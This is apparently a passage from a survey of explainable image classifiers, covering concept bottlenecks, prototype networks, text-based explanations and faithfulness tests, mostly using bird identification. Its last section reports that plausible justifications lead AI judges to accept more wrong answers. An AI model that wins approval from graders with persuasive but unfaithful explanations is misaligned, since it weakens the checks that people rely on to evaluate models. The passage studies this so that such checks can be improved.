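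Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, to find out where the information came from. They then trained a linear classifier to name the species from the finished scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time with ResNet-50, whose features can draw on most or all of the picture. With BagNet, accuracy fell to 43% for patches 33 pixels wide and to 16% for patches 9 pixels wide. Accuracy fell partly because the concept predictions were worse, since a very small patch can't show a shape or pattern properly. Adding the species label to the training of the 33-pixel version raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

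Even with small patches, a score did not always come from the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. The model was using the highly distinctive head as a substitute for the rest of the bird. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

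The researchers also tested how a concept embedding model responded when they blurred the body part that a concept refers to. This popular variant gives every concept a list of numbers as well as a score from 0 to 1. The scores fell by only 0.034 on average, even though the label changed in 19.4% of cases. A user would see almost the same score for "white wing" after the wing was blurred.

This also makes corrections unreliable. If the score for "white sides" follows the shape of the head, $f$ will have learned to use it as evidence about the head. When a birdwatcher looks at the sides and corrects the score, the label then changes for a reason unrelated to the sides. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, but corrections can work as intended only if the scores for the named features are accurate.

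One proposed repair is to round every score to yes or no before calculating the label, as in the "hard" concept models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.99 and 0.91, but it helps little with species-wide labels, because the pattern of yeses and noes across 112 concepts can still identify the species. In the audit, rounding a standard model's scores lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on them only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for individual photographs, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

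Shi and colleagues instead remove the freely adjustable final layer. Their model turns each class name into scores for the same concepts and chooses the class whose scores best match those of the photograph. This prevents a final layer from learning to recover the class from random concepts. However, training still rewards correct labels, so the scores could carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

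Some leakage may be acceptable. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete list of concepts may need additional information to give accurate labels. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and ask only that researchers identify where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Comparing patches with learned examples

Concept models usually need concept labels for every training image, which are expensive, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. Prototype networks need only the species labels. They learn a set of typical patches and classify a new photograph by its resemblance to them. The original prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It works as follows, according to *Beyond $L_2$* (2026):

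1. Convert the photograph into a grid of patches, each with a list of features $z_l$.
2. Calculate the distance $d_{l,j}$ between each patch and each prototype $p_j$, and turn it into a similarity:

$$\text{sim}(z_l, p_j) = \log\left(\frac{d_{l,j}^2 + 1}{d_{l,j}^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

3. Keep the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. Multiply these values by learned weights and add them up to get the class scores.

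With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 2 gives about 0.4. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that during training, the program sets each prototype equal to the features of the nearest patch in the training photographs. The program can therefore show the user that patch beside the matching part of the new photograph.

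The comparison is a good explanation only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to the user. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression, which people barely notice, can drastically lower the similarity score between two patches. Conversely, *This looks like what?* (2025) discusses a photograph for which ProtoTree, a related network, gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to a person. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching patches, and most of the other methods produced less convincing matches than ProtoPNet. In the HIVE experiments, people still believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, even though mismatches of this kind could have warned them that the labels were wrong.

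A match that looks right can also be ambiguous. An image patch from a goldeneye's head contains a yellow eye, dark feathers and part of a white marking, and a pair of such patches does not show which of these features made them similar. If it was the eye, the match does not help distinguish the two goldeneye species, because both have yellow eyes.

### Telling which class the model chose

Showing several examples of each prototype may reduce this ambiguity. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) keeps an existing network and replaces only its last stage. It mixes the feature maps with a matrix $U$ that rotates the features without changing distances, so that each new map can respond to a single pattern. It then keeps only the strongest positive and strongest negative value from each map, and adds these up with non-negative weights. To explain a label, it shows the five training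 patches that most activate each of the five most important maps.

To test InfoDisent's explanations, the researchers showed people a photograph with two explanations, one for each of the model's two most likely classes, and asked which class the model had chosen. With 60 participants per dataset, people were right 64.7% of the time on CUB and 59.3% on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. In separate studies on CUB with the same kind of task, users were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which is no better than chance, and 67.9% with LucidPPN, another prototype network. The task is hard because the two most likely birds are often similar, but InfoDisent's explanations were meant to make the model's choice clear, and users still got it wrong more than a third of the time.

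InfoDisent did not prevent misplaced belief either. In a second study, people accepted 80.7% of its correct predictions on CUB but also 57.3% of its wrong ones.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, go further and leave the classifier's output exactly as it was. They also rotate the features, but they build the reverse rotation into the final weights $W$:

$$(W U^\top)(U\phi) = W\phi$$

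The method then uses an image generator to draw the prototypes, so nobody needs access to the training images, which may be confidential medical images. It adjusts the generator's text input until one chosen feature dominates the others at the place where that feature is strongest.

On ImageNet, people picked the explanation that matched the photograph 73% of the time. Borycki and colleagues compare this with 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks differed. They drew the wrong explanations from randomly selected classes, which are usually easier to reject than the model's second choice. Participants' accuracy was lower on CUB, where the classes look more alike. Borycki and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

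The two rotations cancel, so the labels can't change, but the generated pictures may not explain them. A feature that responds to a white patch might lead the generator to draw a whole duck on a lake, and the user would still have to work out which part mattered. The program marks the most active area with a box, but Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may work poorly on unfamiliar subjects.

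### Matching bird parts to written descriptions

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, use words instead of example patches and attach each description to one part of the bird. GPT-4 wrote 12 short descriptions for every species, covering parts such as the wings, throat and beak. PEEB finds the same parts in the photograph and calculates the score of species $c$ as

$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{12} v_i \cdot t_{c,i}$$

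where $v_i$ contains the features of part $i$ in the photograph and $t_{c,i}$ contains the features of its description. The species' name does not appear in the calculation.

This formula works well for comparing similar species. The difference between two scores is $\sum_i v_i \cdot (t_{A,i} - t_{B,i})$, so any part with the same description for both species drops out, and the remaining terms show how much each part contributed to the choice. The division into parts is also a limitation, because CUB labels the beak, eyes and forehead but not the cheek. The goldeneyes' face patch would therefore have to appear in the description of a neighbouring part.

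Users can change PEEB's classifications by editing its text descriptions of species. In one example, PEEB labelled an eastern bluebird an indigo bunting because the bluebird was not among its 200 species. The researchers copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, rewrote those for the throat and wings using a bird guide, and added the result as a new species. PEEB then chose the right label without retraining. The match score between the bird's wings and their description rose from 0.57 to 0.74.

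To test whether the descriptions mattered, Pham and colleagues swapped them at random between species. Accuracy on CUB fell from 64.33% to 0.88%, which is close to guessing. An earlier classifier that combined descriptions with species names fell only from 53.78% to 52.88%, so the descriptions had almost no effect on the labels it chose.

This is strong evidence that PEEB uses the text, but weaker evidence that it uses the parts. The network that produces the features for a wing processes the whole photograph, so those features may also carry information about the head or the water, as the concept scores did. Blurring the wing and checking whether its match falls would test more directly whether PEEB uses the parts.

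### Relations and shapes

Some field marks depend on how parts are arranged. A western grebe's black cap extends below its eye, which the labels "black cap" and "red eye" don't express. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which finds such arrangements in an ordinary network after training. It identifies the patterns that contributed most to a label, outlines them in the picture and records relations such as "right of" or "above". A logic program then searches for rules that reproduce the network's answers. One rule classified an object as a teapot rather than a vase if the spout was to the right of the handle, but this condition holds only for teapots that face right.

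CoReX plays no part in the network's decisions, so its rules could reach the same answers for different reasons. On the datasets where Finzel and colleagues compared the two, the rules agreed with the network on at least 98.6% of the pictures. When the researchers switched off the patterns that appeared in the rules, the network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.30 for faces with correctly or wrongly placed features. It did not fall for teapots and vases, so the network could classify those pictures without the patterns in the rules.

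Four people experienced in identifying birds then ranked explanations of how the network classified similar sparrows and blackbirds. For example, it had to separate Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows. The experts ranked heatmaps combined with verbal rules above either one alone, which fits the evidence from rocks that people learn best from descriptions linked to locations. They agreed with each other fairly well about the sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all about the blackbirds (0.18). The experts also ranked official species descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone, even though these descriptions contain no information about the network, so the rankings measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

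A drawing can show a shape that is hard to describe. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, start from a concept bottleneck model, locate each concept with a heatmap and turn the important lines into a sketch. They adjust the strokes to minimise

$$-\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa \kappa$$

where $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are CLIP's features for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend.

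The researchers tested the sketches on facial expressions with 176 people, who saw each picture for a fraction of a second. People recalled more relevant concepts, such as a raised eyebrow, from these sketches than from heatmaps or other line drawings, except at the shortest display time. In interviews about skin lesions, some of the ten participants found heatmaps too blurred to judge a lesion's border. However, one said the sketches took longer to understand than a simple outline. Nobody tested the sketches on birds, although a line could easily distinguish a round patch from a crescent.

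The drawing step weakens the connection to the classifier. The term with $z_y$ makes the sketch look more like the predicted label, so if the classifier mistook a common goldeneye for a Barrow's, the sketch might give it a more crescent-shaped patch. Zhang and colleagues say that the sketch goes beyond the original model's computation, and call the process rationalisation. In the facial expression experiment, they asked people which expression the picture conveyed, which measures how well the picture communicates, not how well people understand the classifier.

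### The cost in accuracy

The table compares classifiers that have readable units with ordinary networks of the same type. The ImageNet figures for InfoDisent come from Borycki and colleagues.

| Classifier | Dataset | Ordinary network | With readable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | CUB | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | CUB | 82.5% | 76.0% |
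| ProtoPNet (ResNet-34) | CUB | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| InfoDisent (ResNet-34) | CUB | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| InfoDisent (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| InfoDisent (Swin-S) | ImageNet | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| ProDG (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 80.8% | 80.8% |

Most of these losses in accuracy are small, and on knee X-rays two of Koh and colleagues' three concept models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Shi and colleagues' model was 3.94% less accurate than CLIP on average when they adapted both to the dataset. PEEB reached 88.80% accuracy on CUB after further training, compared with 81–87% for other explainable classifiers, but it had first been trained on almost 300,000 bird photographs.

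A small loss of accuracy is reassuring only if the readable units determine the label. The joint concept model lost only 2.4 percentage points, but joint training is one way hidden information enters the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to a small patch and trained it without the species label, accuracy on CUB was 43%. That is close to what the human annotations alone can support, so a better list of concepts, with labels that describe each photograph, may do more than a larger network to improve accuracy without relying on hidden information.

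## Explanations written in words after the decision

A sentence can state that the roundness of the patch on a goldeneye's face matters, which a heatmap over the face does not show. The labels on the arrows did this for the students who learned similar birds. PEEB and concept bottleneck models also calculate the class from named features or descriptions. Many other systems choose a class first and write a sentence about it afterwards. Because that sentence has no influence on the choice, it can describe the bird correctly but misstate how the classifier chose the class.

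### Sentences that fit the picture and the species

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An introspection explanation describes how a model reached its output, for example that it chose "western grebe" because a certain filter responded strongly. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. The researchers generated justifications because these may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

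Each sentence was meant to be true of the photograph and to distinguish the bird's species from others. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" may describe a western grebe correctly, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A general definition of the downy woodpecker may mention a red spot on the head that the bird in the photograph does not have.

A bird classifier with 84% accuracy on CUB supplied its image features and the predicted species to a second network, which wrote the sentence one word at a time. This network learned from descriptions that people had written for each CUB photograph. For a photograph $I$ of species $C$, training minimises

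$$-\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\bigl[\,p(C\mid \tilde w)\,\bigr]$$

The first term rewards the network for predicting each next word $w_{t+1}$ of a person's description. For the second, the network writes its own sentence $\tilde w$, and a separate program predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is the probability that the program assigns to the correct species. The program could distinguish the two goldeneye species from "a duck with a round white face patch" but not from "a black-and-white duck with a yellow eye". Choosing a word is a discrete step, so no gradient of the reward can pass back through it. The researchers therefore used REINFORCE, a method that makes a sentence more likely in proportion to the reward it earned.

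Two experienced birdwatchers ranked five sentences for each of 91 photographs, from 1 for the best explanation to 5 for the worst. The full model's sentences had an average rank of 2.78, only slightly better than the 3 that a random order would give. Sentences written from the species label alone, without the photograph, came second at 2.92. The birdwatchers evidently found a standard description of the species almost as good an explanation as a sentence based on the photograph.

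Neither term of the formula depends on what the classifier used to make its decision. The sentence does depend on the label, so a wrong label can produce false evidence for itself. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the sentence included colours that were not in the picture.

### Checking the sentence against the picture

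Even with ordinary labels, such errors were common. In a follow-up, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, noted that the 2016 model could name features that were typical of a species but absent from the photograph. They added a program called a phrase-critic, which works as follows:

1. Generate 100 candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. Break each one into phrases such as "red beak", and use an existing network to find the region that best matches each phrase.
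3. Score how well the phrases and regions fit together, and keep the best sentence among those that are fluent enough.

The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with altered details, such as "yellow beak" in place of "yellow belly". Online workers then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62.0% of sentences with the critic, compared with 52.1% without it. In one of the remaining errors, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak because the bird was holding a red fruit.

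The critic can also help explain why an image belongs to one class and not another. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, it picks the phrase from descriptions of the cormorant that fits the auklet's photograph worst. The resulting explanation is that the bird does not have a long flat bill. A heatmap could not show this, because the photograph contains no long flat bill to mark.

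All these checks compare words with a photograph. They make a justification more accurate, which is what a learner needs, but they do not show whether the classifier used the beak. Hendricks and colleagues therefore call their sentences rationalizations.

### Adding a narrative to a heatmap

Language models can now write such sentences without special training. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people who work with an image classifier. Participants identified dog breeds with the classifier's help, seeing either a Grad-CAM heatmap or a heatmap with a narrative written by GPT-4o. Every participant saw both kinds of explanation, each with right and wrong predictions, so the researchers could compare the same people across all four combinations.

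The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. People were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction when it came with a narrative. Similar dog breeds are a hard test for such narratives because one description may fit several breeds.

Naiseh and colleagues were also interested in understanding. They compared agreement with the classifier, confidence, accuracy, and how well confidence matched accuracy. These outcomes show how much people relied on the classifier, but not whether they understood it or the dogs any better.

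People may well feel that they understand more when a graphic comes with a written explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 participants graphics from five explanation methods, including LIME and heatmaps, with and without text that a language model had generated from each graphic. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Participants with the least experience of such graphics gained the most. These ratings don't show whether participants understood the graphics correctly or whether the extra trust was deserved.

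A study of skin lesions suggests the danger depends on what the reader already knows. In the study, described in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed lesions from pictures with an AI's help. When the AI was right, text from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone or similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the text and by 14.6% with the answer alone.

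Physicians were much harder to mislead. Text explanations did not significantly change how much they benefited from the AI's answer, but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Physicians could compare the stated reasons with what they knew about skin. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, on research with the same two kinds of participants, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Such explanations are hard to contradict and give beginners nothing to learn.

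### Models that label and explain

The narratives about dogs came from a different model than the labels. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures and text, can produce both the label and the explanation. Even then, the explanation may not describe the calculation that led to the label.

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, measured how much such explanations reduce accuracy. They showed four models one or five labelled pictures per class, for two to four classes, then asked them to classify a new picture. The pictures came from sets of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In one condition, the models gave only a label. The other four required increasingly formal explanations, up to statements in description logic, a formal language in which a program can check whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and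 definitions.

Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% to 90.1%. Most of this fall came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, as the averages for the other three show:

| What the model had to produce | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Explanation in ordinary language | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| List of the decisive features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
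| Features with if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Statements in description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Without Qwen, accuracy drops 0.8 points from the simplest condition to the most formal, within the uncertainty of these averages. Explaining in ordinary language barely lowered accuracy. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, that a small model may classify worse when it must also write in an unfamiliar formal language. The researchers suggest that models do poorly at this because they aren't trained to do it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the four, lost less than a point, and stronger models may lose even less.

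In preliminary tests, a model could name a flower correctly but give the wrong number of petals in its explanation. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored the explanations on nine qualities. The quality most consistently related to accuracy was whether an explanation named features that separate the chosen class from the others. Its correlation with accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.35 for explanations written in ordinary language, as feature lists or as rules. Naming these features helps a learner, and here it was also a weak sign that the label was right. But the scores came from comparing the explanation with the picture, so they measure how good the explanation was, not whether it was faithful to how the model made its decision.

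### Editing the feature that the explanation cites

Anyone with access to a model can test its explanations by changing the picture. If a model identifies a stop sign and cites its octagonal shape, an experimenter can make the sign round and ask again. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated this test for vision-language models (VLMs), another name for models that take in pictures and produce text:

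1. Ask the model a question about a picture and then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Use a language model to list the visible features that the explanation gives as reasons.
3. Have an image editor change one of these features and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Check that the change is mostly in the right place.
5. Ask the original question again and have a language model judge the new answer and explanation.

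A model passes on an edited picture only if both its new answer and its new explanation fit that picture. The answer doesn't always have to change. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still correctly answer "car" after the headlights are edited out, but it fails if it still cites the headlights. Requiring a different answer every time would unfairly penalise explanations that list several features when any one of them is enough.

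Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects in space. They changed up to two features per picture:

| Model | New answer fits, first edit | New explanation fits, first edit | Both fit, average over edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62% | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65% | 51% | 47% |
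| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 60% |

Every model failed at least 40% of the time. Answers fitted the edited pictures more often than explanations did, so models sometimes gave an acceptable answer while citing something that was no longer there. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor had replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again, so its second explanation could not have come from strings in the picture.

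A failure like this is fairly strong evidence against an explanation, although it doesn't identify the cause. The model may have misread the new picture, or it may have relied on what rackets usually look like. A pass is much weaker evidence in its favour, and Ding and colleagues treat it only as a sign that these edits exposed no inconsistency.

For example, suppose that a model labels a duck "common goldeneye" and cites the round face patch, but actually relies on the white sides. After the patch is edited out, the model gives the same label and now cites the sides. The model passes the test because the sides are enough to identify the bird, even though its first explanation was false. If the model instead relies on ripples in the water and never mentions them, the test does not detect this shortcut, because it changes only features that the explanation cites and so leaves the ripples in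 every edited picture.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the check on the edits allows up to 30% of the pixels outside the target region to change, and those changes might have caused the new answer. A comparison with edits to random regions, like the one DeGrave and colleagues made with X-rays, would make a pass more informative.

The scoring appears fairly reliable. Two people judged 100 of the edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their shared judgement in 83 of those 88 cases. But the exact percentages depend on the tools. With FLUX.2 Max as the image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60% when one language model chose the features and judged the results, and 54% when another did.

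### Training an explanation to follow the classifier

An ordinary image classifier can't answer questions about its labels, so someone has to build an explainer for it. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, tried to make such an explainer follow the classifier's own calculation. Their method explains classifiers that take a picture with some text, such as a meme or a question about a photograph. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate explainer that starts from the classifier's internal features:

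1. The classifier's encoder turns the picture and text into a list of numbers, $c$, from which its final layers, $\mathcal{C}_1$, calculate the label.
2. A small network converts $c$ into a starting signal for GPT-2, an early language model, which then writes the explanation.
3. Another network condenses GPT-2's scores for all the words in its vocabulary into a list as long as $c$.
4. A copy of the final layers, $\mathcal{C}_2$, calculates a label from this list.

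Training rewards GPT-2 for writing what people wrote about the same examples, and $\mathcal{C}_2$ for giving the same output as $\mathcal{C}_1$. Two systems can agree on their outputs and still work differently inside, so a further step, the interchange intervention, compares their workings. The program processes one example and records the values of a random 20% of the units in $\mathcal{C}_1$ and the matching units in $\mathcal{C}_2$. It then processes a second example with the recorded values forced into those units. The outputs are now a mixture of two examples, and training minimises the difference between them:

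$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P^{\text{INT}}_{\mathcal{C}_1} \,\|\, P^{\text{INT}}_{\mathcal{C}_2}\bigr)$$

The two $P$s are the probabilities that the layers give after the swap, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the paper's illustration, the original layers give three classes probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after a swap, and the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Training would push the copy's values towards the original's.

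Training on human explanations pulls a written explanation away from the classifier's reasons whenever those differ from the reasons a person would give. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. In one example, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on in a photograph. GPT-2 trained only on human explanations referred to the sky above the clouds, much as a person might. CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The researchers think the classifier may be using a shortcut, treating a black-and-white picture as a sign of a storm. They don't report the obvious check of adding colour to the photograph.

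The trade-off is large for some classifiers. For VisualBERT on questions about photographs, the full method scored 40 out of 100 on the main measure of faithfulness, compared with 11 for training on human explanations alone. Word overlap with the human explanations fell from 0.57 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method had the highest faithfulness score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, counting a version with only part of the extra training. If a classifier used the same features as people, there would be no reason for faithfulness to conflict with similarity to human explanations.

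These scores measure whether the explainer gives the same labels as the classifier, including after changes to the classifier's internal features, but not whether the stated reason is the real one. For example, if the classifier outputs "yes", the explanations "yes because it is black and white" and "yes because the clouds are dark" agree with it equally well.

A related weakness is that $\mathcal{C}_2$ receives GPT-2's scores for the whole vocabulary, while a reader sees only the chosen words. Tiny differences among the scores could carry information about the label that is absent from the sentence, like the information leakage in concept bottleneck models. The proof that CAuSE mirrors the classifier requires the path through GPT-2 to reproduce all the numbers in $c$, which a sentence of seven words could hardly do. The proof therefore applies to the complete network, not to the sentence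 alone.

Two annotators rated how well 150 explanations justified the classifier's answer, without looking at the human explanations. CAuSE averaged 2.49 out of 5, and GPT-2 trained only on human explanations averaged 2.29. Following the classifier more closely therefore did not make the explanations seem much less useful, though both averages were only between "fair" and "good".

### AI judges and plausible reasons

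Researchers increasingly use AI models to grade answers and explanations, as in the experiments on the downsides of explaining and on edited pictures. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation changes the grade given to the same answer. The researchers showed 14 AI judges a picture, a question and a proposed answer. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

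| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plausible explanation made the judges accept more answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this general willingness to accept from the ability to tell right from wrong. If $r_w$ and $r_c$ are the rejected shares of wrong and correct answers, the two quantities are

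$$d' = z(r_w) - z(r_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(r_w) + z(r_c)\bigr]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater willingness to accept. With the average shares in the table, an ordinary justification lowers $c$ from about −0.46 to −0.84 but changes $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The researchers' own calculation, made separately for each judge, also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination. Average accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra correct acceptances nearly made up for the extra wrong ones, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would hide most of the effect.

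The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when the explanation was empty, generic text, and much more likely when it was taken from a different question. Adding persuasive techniques to an ordinary justification had no further effect on average. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not follow the pattern in the main test and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average but made at least one of them slightly worse.

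No people judged the answers in this experiment, so it does not show how people respond to explanations, but it is relevant to research that relies on AI judges. When a judge scores a model's label and explanation together, a well-written reason may raise the score of a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues reduced this risk by telling their judge what the edit had changed and by comparing its verdicts with people's. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also compared their judge's scores with people's, and found rank correlations above 0.60 for six of the nine qualities. That is reasonable agreement about the quality of an explanation, but neither the judge nor the people could see what the model had relied on.
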